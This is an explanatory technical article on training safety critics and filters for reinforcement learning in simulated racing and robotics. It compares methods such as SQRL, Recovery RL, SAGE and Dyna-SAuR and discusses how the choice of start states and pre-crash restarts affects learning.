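The critic badly needs examples of failure, but it trains only on vetoed episodes. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that training on the full record would make it too pessimistic. Early in training the policy acts almost at random, so a crash often follows even a careful action, and the critic would attribute the crash to that action. If the braking car brakes for one step with 150 m to go and a reckless driver then accelerates into the wall, the critic would learn that braking was dangerous.

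A learner that uses the safety Bellman equation avoids this problem in principle, because its target uses the best next action instead of the recorded one. Oh and colleagues can therefore let a reckless driver control the car's approach without the critic learning to rate every fast approach as hopeless. SQRL trades off examples of danger against a fair estimate of risk, and each improvement in its veto leaves fewer failures to learn from.

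Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in simulation on two-dimensional navigation, a four-legged walking robot and a five-fingered hand. They report substantially fewer falls and dropped objects than with standard methods or earlier safe methods, and faster, more stable learning of the new tasks.

The discount factor limits how far these results carry over to fast cars. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) reports that SQRL originally used γ = 0.7. With that value, a crash that is certain to happen in 10 steps counts as a risk of under 3%. At 40 m/s the braking car needs five seconds to stop, or 150 steps at 30 steps a second. A certain crash that far ahead counts as a risk of practically zero with γ = 0.7, but 30% with γ = 0.992. The lower value may have suited SQRL's own tasks, which had their own time scales.

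*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that the learner produce its own failures. It starts from stored recordings that show ways to fail and need not include any successes. A person can supervise the collection, or the recordings can come from earlier tasks that went wrong. In the paper's example, a robot must navigate a maze without touching the walls, and the recordings are a few controlled demonstrations in which it hits them.

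The program first uses these recordings to train a safety critic, with the same kind of equation as SQRL. It also uses them to train a *recovery policy* that picks actions with low estimated risk. The task policy then begins to learn, proposing an action at each step. If the critic's risk estimate for that action is above a set limit, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning from every new step, so the recordings only have to be good enough for the initial training.

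When the recovery policy steps in, the program stores the result for the task policy as if the task policy's own proposed action had produced it. Otherwise the task policy would never learn that proposing a dangerous action brings no progress, and it might keep proposing the same one.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five others on six simulated tasks. By their measure of task successes against failures, it was 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was 3 times as efficient. The comparison covers the whole system, including the separate recovery policy, so the gain can't all be attributed to the recordings.

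Neither method removes the run-up. Someone who records failures in Assetto Corsa still has to accelerate from a standstill every time. But a recording can be reused in any number of later training runs, while the warmup and initialisation phases have to be repeated in full for each new learner.

Part of such a recording already exists. The dataset published with *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* contains 2.3 million steps by 15 human drivers, five of them beginners who had never used a racing simulator. It also contains 64 million steps from policies that learned from scratch, and such policies often crash. About 940,000 of the human steps were driven in the same car model that Oh and colleagues used. However, the data comes from other circuits, with only one car on the track. A critic could learn from it how the car behaves when it brakes too late,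 but nothing about collisions with other cars.

### Learning beside a driver who is still learning

Chen and colleagues' system, SAGE, drives a simulated racing car round the Thruxton circuit in England from a camera image and the car's speed. A performance policy tries to go fast, and a safety policy takes over when the safety critic's value, Q, falls below 3 m. The safety critic uses the discounted safety Bellman equation, with the distance to the edge of the road as its margin. All of these networks start from random values and learn at the same time, without a separate failure stage or a trained warmup driver. Only the network that compresses the camera image is trained beforehand.

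The performance policy therefore serves as both warmup and initialisation. It accelerates because it is rewarded for speed, and it reaches dangerous states because it hasn't yet learned to corner. The program stores every step, whichever policy controlled the car, and trains the safety critic on all of them. Each training episode starts at a random place on the track, which the Assetto Corsa reset doesn't offer.

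Each run lasts 250,000 steps, about a fiftieth as many as in the racing filter's training, and begins with 2,000 steps of random driving. These random steps include failures, but at low speed. An agent that keeps driving at random averages 12 km/h and completes 0.5% of a lap, or about 19 m, before its episode ends.

Chen and colleagues compared SAGE with the same performance policy on its own, and with that policy guarded by a fixed safety controller. They computed the controller from a simple car model with four state variables. The table shows the results over five training runs and the spread between runs.

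| Driver | Take-over threshold | Share of lap completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance policy alone | none | 62% ± 39 | 48 km/h |
| With fixed safety controller | 4.2 m | 49% ± 42 | 34 km/h |
| With fixed safety controller | 3.0 m | 26% ± 11 | 50 km/h |
| SAGE, with learned safety policy | 3.0 m | 80% ± 23 | 53 km/h |

SAGE has the best average, but its lead over the unguarded policy is uncertain. If the spreads are standard deviations, the 18-point gap has a standard error of about 20. SAGE's advantage is clearer at the start of training, when it got much further round the track than the unguarded policy, even though its safety critic also began untrained.

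The fixed controller shows why training data from high speeds matter. With the threshold at 4.2 m, it helped a beginner policy complete almost 80% of a lap, compared with about 5% without the controller, by braking so hard that the car averaged less than 10 km/h. The performance policy then learned to drive faster without triggering the controller, and it completed less of the lap. The controller's emergency action was to brake and steer as hard as possible. At the higher speeds this made the tyres lose grip and the car spin, because the controller's simple model did not include skidding. A learned critic can correct such an error, but only if the training data include the car near its limits at those speeds.

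In SAGE those data arrive gradually, as the performance policy improves, whereas the trained warmup drivers of Oh and colleagues reach high speeds from the first episode. SAGE's safety policy also takes over whenever the critic detects danger, so the car reaches the boundary less often as the critic improves. Chen and colleagues write that in practice they would expect to train the safety critic beforehand, on a simple model or recorded data, and then refine it through driving, which they consider better than a random start.

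They also compared the learning rules while keeping the data-collecting policy fixed. On two small problems with known answers, they trained critics on the same data from a random policy, using either the safety Bellman equation or SQRL's rule. In one problem, a particle has to stay within a stretch of line. In the other, a simplified car has to reach a circle. The score was the chance that a critic ranks a randomly chosen safe state above a randomly chosen unsafe one. The safety Bellman equation scored close to 1 on both problems, while SQRL's rule did reasonably well on the particle but not on the car.

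The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours the safety Bellman equation, which receives a distance at every step, while SQRL's rule receives only a signal when a failure occurs. They also computed the targets using the known best action, which a real learner doesn't have. Even so, for the particle, the critic trained with the safety Bellman equation learned nothing reliable about states outside the safe set, because episodes ended at failure, which cut off the data from that region.

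Researchers still collect data first for some filters that work from camera images. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) describes this approach in four simulated environments. The researchers use the data from each environment to train a world model (a network that predicts how the scene will change) and a classifier that recognises failures, and then train the safety filter. Training the world model takes one to two days for each combination of environment and vision network type, and training the filter takes about as long.

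A learner that practises inside a world model doesn't depend on the simulator's reset, because it can start from any recorded scene. But dangerous states are then scarce in the recordings. A world model trained on uneventful laps has no basis for predicting what happens after a missed braking point, and a filter trained inside it would inherit its prediction errors.

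## Which start states should be chosen when the simulator can be set to any state?

When a simulator can start the car at any position and speed, the car doesn't have to drive to the chosen state first, but the engineer has to decide which states to start from and how often to use each. Some researchers sample start states from the whole state space, some use states that a good policy visits, and some favour states shortly before a failure.

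### Drawing from the whole state space

The simplest scheme picks a random value for every state variable. Hsu and colleagues' convergence proof assumes random starts like these, where any state is possible. For example, the braking car could start anywhere from 0 to 300 m from the wall, at any speed from 0 to 40 m/s, with all combinations equally likely. The table compares these starts with the steps of the earlier episode, in which the car accelerates from rest into the wall.

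| State | Share of random starts | Share of steps in the crash from rest |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortably safe | 86% | 79% |
| Near-failure | 3% | 3% |
| Unrecoverable or crashed | 11% | 18% |

Random starts spread near-failure states along the whole boundary, although they contain no larger share of them than a crash from rest. In the crash from rest, all ten near-failure steps happen at 38 to 40 m/s. Out of 10,000 random starts, about 333 are near-failure, roughly 20 of them below 10 m/s and 145 above 30 m/s. The network therefore gets examples from both sides of the boundary at every speed. Random starts also take no driving time.

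This stops working as the number of variables grows. If the engineer divides each variable's range into ten intervals, two variables give 100 combinations and seven give 10 million, nearly as many as the racing filter's 12.8 million training steps. Twelve variables give a trillion. But a neural network doesn't need a sample of every combination, because it can interpolate.

The larger problem is that most random combinations don't resemble ordinary driving. A real car also has a sideways speed, a rate of turn and four wheel speeds, among other things. Setting all of these randomly tends to produce a car that is sliding sideways with one wheel locked and another spinning. Suppose there are eight such extra variables, and ordinary driving takes up a fifth of each one's range. Then only one random start in 390,625 resembles ordinary driving, or about 33 out of 12.8 million, and perhaps one of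 those 33 would be near-failure. The figure of a fifth is invented, but any fraction well below one has a similar effect once there are enough variables.

Engineers can randomise a few variables and leave the rest at ordinary values. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues simulated a small car that had to stay inside a square wall and, in one of two tasks, avoid four pillars. The car's sensors give 40 or 72 numbers depending on the task, but the published description mentions only a random starting position inside the wall. In the task with pillars, the car starts well away from them, so the learner still has to drive to the near-failure states beside them.

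The safety networks learned from 2 million steps. A filter that relied on the learned value still let some violations through, even with its threshold tuned for each task. A second filter simulated the fallback policy's next 100 steps before accepting an action, and it allowed no violations in five training runs. The learned value was therefore imperfect, but the experiment can't show whether different start states would have improved it.

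### Matching the states a good policy visits

If random starts waste most of their samples, the engineer needs some way to decide which states deserve them. Kakade and Langford proved a result in 2002 that gives one answer for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises a sum of rewards. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, restate it informally. The upper limit on the gap between the best policy and the learned one is proportional to

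max over x of ρ*(x) / μ(x)

Here ρ*(x) is the share of time that the best policy spends in state x, and μ(x) is the probability of starting there. The ratio is large if training rarely starts in a state that the best policy often visits.

Training can make the average size of the learner's remaining error small over the start states, but performance depends on the average over the states that matter in use. The second average is at most the largest ratio times the first, because switching from the first to the second multiplies each state's weight by at most that ratio.

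Suppose a good driver of the braking car spends 50% of the time at low speed, 45% at high speed with plenty of room and 5% near failure. The table compares two start distributions, each with an assumed average error of 0.1 m over its starts.

| | Mostly slow starts | Even starts |
|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 90% | 33.3% |
| High speed with room | 9.9% | 33.3% |
| Near failure | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| Largest ratio | 50 | 1.5 |
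| Limit on the good driver's average error | 5 m | 0.15 m |

If most episodes start at low speed, the network could be wrong by 100 m in every near-failure state and still have an average error of 0.1 m over its start states. If every episode starts at a standstill, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Learning could still succeed, because the limit describes the worst case and the agent may reach the other states by driving.

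Applying the result to a safety learner takes some care, partly because such a learner tracks the worst margin instead of a sum. It also matters which states the start states are compared with. The safest policy for a car at rest is to stay at rest. This policy visits only harmless states, which a standstill reset matches perfectly, so the ratio is 1. But a safety filter has to work wherever a human driver takes the car. It is therefore more useful to compare the start states with those in which someone will need the filter, including fast approaches to a corner by a driver who has missed the braking point.

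Sharma and colleagues tested how start states affect learning on a tabletop organisation task. One learner began each episode from the task's default starts, while the other began from states that the best policy visits. The researchers evaluated both from the default starts. The second learner improved faster, and its final performance was nearly 18% better.

According to the paper, some of the states the best policy visits are close to the reward. The learner finds the reward quickly from there, then builds on that knowledge when it starts further away. A safety learner could benefit similarly from starting close to failure, since information about a crash spreads back through the safety Bellman equation one step at a time. But this analogy is based on a single task, in which the agent had to reach a goal rather than avoid a failure.

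The experiment also used the best policy's states, which aren't normally available before training. Sharma and colleagues' practical method, MEDAL, replaces them with a small set of demonstrations. It trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrated states from those the agent reaches. A second policy, rewarded for reaching states the classifier labels as demonstrated, returns the agent to useful starts without a simulator reset. In three tasks with sparse rewards, MEDAL matched or beat earlier methods, and on the hardest task it gained more than 40% in success rate while the others failed completely.

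For a racing filter, the demonstrations would have to include near misses, which good drivers rarely supply.

### Starting shortly before a failure

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) chooses start states according to where the current safety filter fails. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model of the physics from recorded data, then trains the filter entirely inside this model, where an episode can start in any state.

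The choice of start states matters because it helps determine where the value network has the most data, and the network tends to be most accurate there. This is because training minimises the network's squared error, weighted by how often each state and action occurs in the data. Eisele and colleagues consider it infeasible to learn an accurate value everywhere for systems as complex as theirs.

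Their formula for the start distribution is

ρ = ν₁ρ₀ + ν₂U(T_F) + ν₃U(T_G)

The first part, ρ₀, contains the task's ordinary start states. T_F is a collection of states from runs that failed, and T_G is a collection of states from runs that earned high task rewards. U means that the program picks uniformly at random from a collection. The weights ν add up to 1. They are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65 for a cart that balances a pole, and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for a simulated two-legged walker.

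The high-reward states help prevent false alarms. A learner trained only near failure might treat every fast approach as dangerous, and an overly cautious filter does the most harm where the task policy performs best. For the braking car, the high-reward states would include driving fast with 150 m to go, where the filter should not intervene.

The program updates both collections as training proceeds:

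1. It trains the filter on simulated runs from the current start distribution. In half of them, on average, the actions come from the task policy with added noise, and in the rest they are pure noise. The filter has to correct these actions to keep the system safe.
2. It evaluates the filter, without exploration noise, on 2,000 runs for the cart or 1,000 for the walker. These runs begin from ordinary starts or high-reward states.
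3. For every run that failed, it goes back from the moment of failure and picks states from a fixed window. For the cart, it picks 10 states from between 50 and 10 steps before the failure. For the walker, it picks 5 from between 100 and 20 steps before. These go into T_F.
4. From the runs that reached their time limit or became too long for the model to predict reliably, it takes those with high task rewards. It adds states to T_G only if the filter's Q-value is above a set threshold.
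5. It trains again from the updated distribution, and stops when the average length of the evaluation runs no longer improves.

The window in step 3 depends on what Eisele and colleagues call the maximum time to failure, the longest that any policy can delay a failure from an unrecoverable state. Any state that precedes a failure by more than this time must have been recoverable. The exact time is usually infeasible to compute, so the researchers guess a range that should contain it and take their states from that range.

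The braking car shows why the range must be chosen carefully. At 40 m/s with slightly less than 100 m to go, braking can delay the crash by almost five seconds, or about 150 steps at 30 steps a second. Going back 150 steps from the crash in the earlier episode therefore guarantees a recoverable state, but the car still has 142 m to spare there. The near-failure states are only 68 to 77 steps before the crash. The cart's window of 10 to 50 steps would contain only unrecoverable states, while a window of 60 to 100 steps would contain all ten near-failure states, which would make up about a quarter of the window. A slower car needs a window closer to the crash, since at 10 m/s braking can delay the crash by only about 38 steps.

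Step 4 uses a second estimate of time to failure, which comes from the filter's own value function. This function doesn't follow the safety Bellman equation. The filter earns 1 for each safe step and, with γ = 0.99, loses 100 when it fails. It also counts as a failure if the run enters a region where the learned physics model is uncertain. For a run that fails after T steps, the discounted total is

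(1 − 2γ^T) / (1 − γ)

This rises from −100 for an immediate failure towards 100 for a run that never fails. Eisele and colleagues rearrange the formula to get a lower bound on the expected time to failure under the current filter. The bound is 69 steps if Q is 0 and 298 steps if Q is 90. It holds for the true Q, so it is unreliable if the network's estimate of Q is wrong.

A state can have a positive Q here even if a crash is unavoidable. For example, if the braking car is at 40 m/s with 96 m to go, it will hit the wall after 120 steps of full braking, yet its Q is about 40. The threshold for high-reward states therefore has to be well above zero in a system where an unavoidable crash can be many steps away.

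Eisele and colleagues compared the full method with a version that used only ordinary starts, over ten training runs each. The ordinary-start version had more failures and earned lower task rewards on both tasks. The researchers attribute the extra failures to the missing near-failure starts and the lower rewards to the missing high-reward starts. This is plausible, but they removed both kinds of start together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The way the filter describes which actions it allows made a bigger difference than the starts.

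The complete method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with. That count excludes any failures while collecting the initial data for the physics model, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, without safety constraints. The filter can train on a near-failure state only if the model is reliable there, so the initial data must include states close to it.

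### Telling a near-failure state from an unrecoverable one

An engineer choosing start states near failure needs to know which side of the boundary each one is on. For the braking car, the stopping distance determines this. For more complicated systems, a simple formula may be much too cautious.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes an example in which a motor has to keep a pendulum within 60 degrees of upright while a disturbance pushes it. The paper compares the learned safe set with a grid solution and with two simpler formulas, one of which is derived by assuming that the motor pushes as hard as it can against the motion. When the pendulum is upright, this formula accepts speeds up to about 1 radian per second, but the true limit, calculated from the published equations, is about 3. An engineer who used the formula would discard many recoverable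 starts, and the starts just inside its boundary would be comfortably safe.

The learned safe set nearly matched the grid solution. A racing car has too many state variables for a grid solution, so its learned safe set must be tested another way.

An engineer could check whether each candidate start state is recoverable by simulating a recovery from it. The filter that had no violations in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* uses this kind of test. It simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car comes almost to a halt without a failure. Success proves that the state is recoverable, as long as the simulator is accurate and stopping is safe. Stopping may not be safe on a race track, because another car can hit a stationary one.

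A crash in the test proves much less, because the fallback policy may be bad. Suppose the braking car's policy uses only half of the available braking. The car needs 200 m to stop from 40 m/s, so it will crash from 150 m, even though full braking would stop it with 50 m to spare. If the engineer discards every start from which the current policy crashes, the learner will never practise the rescues it hasn't yet mastered. It is safer to keep these states, mark them as undecided, and retest them as the policy improves.

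Randomness makes the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states less sharp. Eisele and colleagues call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure for a set number of steps with high probability. Oh and colleagues, whose filter tries the rescue in simulation, more strictly require a probability of 1. They prove that no fixed policy can achieve this from outside the largest safe set. The states outside that set include those with a 1% risk as well as those where a crash is certain. If the braking car can decelerate at 7 to 8 m/s², depending on the road, it needs between 100 and 114 m to stop from 40 m/s. A start at 105 m is then recoverable on a good surface but not in the worst case.

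A car can also be unsafe with plenty of space around it, for example when it is spinning on a slippery road. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* combines the distance to obstacles with a measure of whether the car's sideslip and rate of turn are still stable. The safety value was learned from recordings of extreme driving in a real vehicle, not from chosen start states, so its accuracy depends on how close the recorded drives came to the car's limits.

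### What each kind of start teaches

Start states on both sides of the boundary are useful, but for different parts of the learner. The table shows four start states for the braking car at 40 m/s, assuming it brakes fully from the beginning.

| Distance to the wall | V | Result | Steps until the car stops or crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 50 | Stops with 50 m to spare | 150 |
| 105 m | 5 | Stops with 5 m to spare | 150 |
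| 96 m | −4 | Hits the wall at 8 m/s | 120 |
| 5 m | −95 | Hits the wall at 39 m/s | 4 |

The start at 105 m is the most useful for the fallback policy, because the result depends on what the policy does. The car survives if it brakes at once, but not if it coasts for four steps first. The policy learns which actions matter from the differences between such episodes. From 150 m, the car can coast for more than a second before braking and still stop in time, so mistakes early in training often go unpenalized.

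The start at 96 m mainly helps the value function. Without examples from the far side of the boundary, the network could assign positive values there too. With examples at 105 and 96 m, it has to put the boundary somewhere between them. The start at 5 m also provides a negative example and takes only four steps, but it does little to locate the boundary.

The fallback policy learns less from unrecoverable starts, especially if the episode ends at the crash. The last recorded margin is then just below zero whether the car starts braking 96 m from the wall and hits it at 8 m/s or coasts and hits it at 40 m/s. To train the policy to soften unavoidable crashes, an engineer would have to include the impact speed in the score.

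The reward in Dyna-SAuR does partly distinguish these cases, because every step that failure is delayed counts. From 96 m, the car survives for 120 steps if it brakes and 72 if it coasts, so the filter learns to favour braking. But failure can't always be delayed. The researchers' walker fails if it jumps too high, and no action can prevent that failure once it has left the ground. The value function can learn from mid-air starts that such a jump leads to failure, but the policy has to learn to avoid the jump from starts before take-off.

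These differences suggest concentrating the starts just inside the boundary, with fewer just outside it and enough from ordinary driving to prevent false alarms. The best proportions are unknown. Eisele and colleagues chose different weights for the cart and the walker but did not report comparing alternatives, and their window may contain states from both sides of the boundary.

An engineer who can choose any start state could also correct late hand-overs in the racing filter's initialisation phase directly, for example by starting half a second earlier.

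### Starts in simulated races

Danger in a race depends on the other cars as well as the learner's own speed, so the engineer can also change the start by moving an opponent. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulator of F1TENTH, a racing class for small model cars. When the learner's car has overtaken an opponent and stayed ahead for five seconds, a new opponent appears at a random place further along the track. The learner's car is already at speed, so it doesn't have to accelerate from rest before the next encounter. After a collision, the simulator holds the car in place for three seconds and returns it to the nearest point on the centre line, which resembles the reset in Assetto Corsa.

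Three filters were tested in 1,000 two-lap races each. The first is designed only to avoid failure. The second is also designed to pass the opponent safely, and the third, which is new, is designed to pass and then stay safely ahead.

| Filter | Races without a collision | Successful overtakes per race |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids failure only | 98.2% | 1.0 |
| Also gets past safely | 56.8% | 3.6 |
| Also stays safely ahead | 98.0% | 9.6 |

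Because a new opponent appears only after a successful pass, the number of encounters depends on how well the car drives. With the filter that only avoids failure, the car tends to stay stuck behind a slower one, while with the new filter it meets about ten opponents in a race. A training setup with the same rule would therefore give a weak learner very little practice against different opponents. The engineer could avoid this by replacing the opponent after a fixed time, whether or not the car has passed it.

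The new filter also has two value functions that need different experience. One describes whether the car can stay safely ahead, and the other whether it can safely get ahead. If the car always starts behind its opponent, the first function gets no data from being ahead until the car passes. Starting some episodes with the car already in front would remove that delay. Oh and colleagues don't report which start states they used to train either function, so we can't tell from their results how much the choice mattered.

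The quadruped version of the filter, which has to withstand pushes as the robot jumps across a gap, uses a more indirect source of variety. To predict the worst push for any action, an adversary trains on states and actions from many different control policies. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* describes how to collect these policies by saving copies at different points in several training runs. Early copies make mistakes that a finished policy no longer makes, so they lead to states that a good policy would rarely visit. This needs no special reset, but it gives the engineer much less control over how close to failure those states are.

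## Should an agent restart from the moments before its own crashes?

An agent's own crashes show where it needs practice. The program keeps a rolling record of the last few seconds of driving. After a crash, it saves the state from a chosen interval earlier and starts a fraction of later episodes there. This requires a simulator that can restore saved states, which the Assetto Corsa reset cannot do.

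A replay buffer also keeps old crashes, but for each step it records only the action the car took. A restart lets the current policy try a different action from the same state and shows how the episode then ends.

### How far back to go

In the earlier episode, the braking car accelerates from rest 300 m from the wall and crashes 12.2 seconds later. The table lists the states from which it would restart for several intervals.

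| Interval before the crash | Speed | Distance to the wall | V | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 47 m/s | 24 m | −114 m | Hits the wall at 43 m/s |
| 1 s | 45 m/s | 47 m | −80 m | Hits the wall at 36 m/s |
| 2 s | 41 m/s | 90 m | −15 m | Hits the wall at 16 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 39 m/s | 110 m | 15 m | Stops with 15 m to spare |
| 3 s | 37 m/s | 129 m | 43 m | Stops with 43 m to spare |
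| 5 s | 29 m/s | 195 m | 142 m | Stops with 142 m to spare |

Only a narrow range of intervals gives a near-failure start, as with the window in Dyna-SAuR. Here the range is about 2.25 to 2.6 seconds before the crash. If the car restarts 2.5 seconds before the crash and brakes at once, 34 of its 146 steps (23%) are near-failure, compared with 3% for the full episode, and the car needs no run-up.

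How far before a crash the agent should restart depends on how the car crashed. At 40 m/s, a beginner that never brakes needs to go back about 2.5 seconds. A better driver that brakes fully with 96 m to go, slightly too late, hits the wall four seconds later. Going back 2.5 seconds would put it in an unrecoverable state, so it needs to go back more than four. If the interval is fixed to suit the beginner, the share of unrecoverable starts will grow as the policy improves.

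Choosing the interval at random covers both cases but wastes many restarts. For the car that never brakes, a random interval between 1 and 5 seconds gives a near-failure start 8% of the time and an unrecoverable one 31% of the time. The program could instead save the last state to which the safety network gave a positive value, but the crash may have happened because that value was wrong.

### A memory of all visited states

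Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, tested a more general method that doesn't depend on crashes. Their agent stores states it has visited in a restart memory and begins some later episodes from them. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that learns from the current policy's latest runs and then discards them. PPO therefore can't easily replay an old experience, but a restart memory lets the agent return to the state where that experience began.

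They tried three ways of choosing the stored state:

- Uniform restart picks at random from the last 20,000 states.
- Prioritised restart favours states where the value network contradicts itself. It computes δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s), where r is the reward, s the state, s′ the next state and v the network's estimate. The probability of choosing a state is proportional to |δ|, plus a small constant, raised to the power 0.4. A state with ten times the error is about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen.
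- Episodic restart keeps the episodes with the highest total reward and picks a random state from one of them.

In the episodic variant, an episode that happens to have an easy goal scores well, so the agent restarts from it often and soon fills the memory with more episodes of the same goal. To prevent this, Tavakoli and colleagues file each restarted run under the ordinary episode it branched from and keep at most 10 per episode.

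In every experiment, 10% of the agent's training steps came from runs that started from states stored in the memory. Every evaluation run began from the ordinary starting states.

| Task | Restart variants | Runs per method | Result compared with plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | Uniform, prioritised | 5 | Slightly better, with prioritised just ahead |
| Walking without falling (Humanoid) | Uniform, prioritised | 5 | Clearly better, with uniform ahead |
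| Moving a gripper to a goal (FetchReach) | Episodic | 10 | Slightly better |
| Throwing a ball into a goal (Thrower) | Episodic | 42 | Just under 50% success in every run, while plain PPO learned nothing useful in 80% of runs |

For the Thrower result, Tavakoli and colleagues counted only runs in which the ball hit the goal by chance within the first 50,000 steps, about 10% of all runs. The experiment shows that a restart memory helps an agent build on a lucky success, but not that it makes the first success more likely.

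In the runner and walking tasks, restarted runs lasted at most 10 steps, while ordinary episodes could last 1,000. If the restart memory supplied 10% of a million steps, those steps would include at least 10,000 restarted runs. The other 900,000 steps would include only 900 ordinary episodes if each lasted its full length, so restarted runs would make up more than 90% of all episodes.

Such short runs would suit a safety learner less well. If the braking car restarts 2.5 seconds before the crash and keeps accelerating, V falls from 15 to −5 m within 10 steps. The car has crossed the boundary, but the run ends two seconds before it hits the wall, so the learner has to rely on the network's estimate for the last state, which may be wrong. The car needs all 146 steps to complete a rescue.

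The prioritised and uniform variants each came out ahead once, and an informal follow-up didn't settle which is better. The episodic variant returns the agent to its successes, so for safety it has the opposite aim to a pre-crash restart. Tavakoli and colleagues also warn that changing where episodes start can bias what a network with limited capacity learns, which is one reason to keep the ordinary starts as well.

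### What restoring a state adds in theory

In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) study an agent that can return to any state it has already visited. They prove that such an agent can learn efficiently under weaker assumptions than existing guarantees for ordinary episodes require.

The benefit comes from being able to repeat an action from exactly the same state. Suppose a learner is choosing between two value functions, and traffic is equally likely to take the car from its current state to one worth 0 or one worth 10. The current state is then worth 5. The first function gets all three values right, but on any single visit its prediction of 5 differs from the next state's value by 5, a squared error of 25. The second wrongly predicts 7 for the current state and 8 for both next states, so its squared error is only 1. A learner that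 compared errors from single visits would therefore choose the wrong function.

The program can restore the state, repeat the action many times, and average the next values before making the comparison. The correct candidate's error then falls to 0, and the wrong one's stays at 1.

Algorithms that can't restore states can get around this problem another way, but they need a stronger assumption: applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any candidate value function must give a function that is also a candidate. SimGolf, the algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues, only requires the correct value function to be among the candidates.

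SimGolf also assumes low *coverability*, which means that some single distribution over states and actions gives reasonable weight to everything any policy is likely to visit. Coverability is a largest ratio, like the measure in Kakade and Langford's result, but it takes in all policies instead of just the best one. The agent doesn't need to know the distribution.

This does not yet give a usable method for racing. The proofs concern sums of rewards, not worst margins. Averaging helps only if the outcome is random, but the braking car's physics are deterministic, so repeating an action from the same state always gives the same result. SimGolf also requires too much computation to be practical. A second algorithm, RVFS, is more efficient but depends on stronger assumptions.

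The theorems also don't establish that an agent should return to the moments before a crash. Mhammedi and colleagues describe choosing states as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the agent must explore to learn which states are informative but needs that knowledge to explore efficiently. They point to the practical success of Go-Explore, a method that stores visited states and returns to promising ones. It beat the best conventionally trained agents at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by a wide margin. That game is difficult because rewards are hard to find, whereas a careless driving agent crashes easily.

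### A student trial in CARLA

The most direct test of pre-crash restarts is a small, unreviewed student project. The students trained a PPO agent for 524,288 steps in one of CARLA's towns, among 40 other vehicles. The agent received a colour-coded overhead view of the road and measurements such as its speed and distance from the lane centre. When it crashed, the program saved the position and heading of every vehicle from a set interval before the crash.

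The students then continued training from the same network in two ways, for 16,384 steps each. In one version, half the episodes began from a randomly chosen crash scene, with a small change to the car's heading. In the other, all episodes had ordinary starts. They repeated this second stage with three random seeds.

The students tested each resulting policy in 30 ordinary episodes. They also let the original policy drive until it had produced 10 new crash scenes, which neither version had trained on, and started one episode from each. Restarts seemed to lower the total reward in both tests, although the results varied widely between seeds. The students had expected restarts to help, at least on the crash scenes.

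They suggest that the network may have lost *plasticity*, meaning that long training had left it less able to learn anything new. This doesn't fit the result very well, because both versions continued from the same network and a loss of plasticity would have held back both. It could explain why restarts failed to help, but it less easily explains why they made the policy worse than ordinary training did.

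The short second stage seems a more likely problem. It was 1/32 as long as the first, with room for only 16 full-length episodes. Episodes that start just before a crash also tend to be short. If they lasted 50 steps on average and ordinary ones 500, the restarts would supply only about 1,500 steps. That may be enough to disturb a policy but not to teach it a new skill.

Three seeds are also too few to rule out luck. Even if restarts had done worse with all three, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. All three seeds started from the same trained network, so the experiment can't show whether another network would have responded differently.

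The students always restarted the agent the same interval before a crash, but they don't give the interval's length. If it was too short, many restarts were unrecoverable, and the agent mostly learned that every action ended badly. For future work, they propose varying the interval and adding crash scenes earlier in training.

There may be a simpler fault, since the students list only position and heading among the saved information. If the program didn't save speeds, the cars would have restarted at rest or at some default speed, which would have removed most of the danger. For example, the braking car is close to the limit when it is 110 m from the wall at 39 m/s, but completely safe when it is standing still at the same place.

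Total reward, which the students compared instead of crash rates, is also a poor guide to safety. The agent earned reward for speed and lost it for collisions, steering, leaving the lane, excessive speed and sideways acceleration, so a policy that had learned to slow down could have crashed less often and still scored lower.

The project therefore gives little reason to reject the method, but it does show that adding crash scenes to an otherwise ordinary training run may not help.

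### Choosing restored states by regret

A crash only shows that the policy failed, not that it could have done better. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, address this with a method called RARE, which estimates how much room for improvement each saved state offers. It works in a cycle:

1. During training, the program saves states that look informative, either because the network's values there contradict each other or because the agent has rarely seen similar states.
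2. At regular intervals training pauses, and the program reduces this archive to a fixed number of varied states.
3. It runs the current policy many times from each archived state and each ordinary start, to estimate a score such as the probability of reaching the goal.
4. It subtracts this score from the best one that earlier evaluations recorded for similar states. The difference is the estimated *regret*. If it has no earlier score, it assumes that a perfect one is possible.
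5. Training resumes, with more attention to the states with high regret.

One variant, RARE-ID, starts more episodes from high-regret states. The other, RARE-PR, picks archived states uniformly but replays more data from episodes that began in high-regret states. Both put more weight on archived states as the policy improves from the ordinary starting states.

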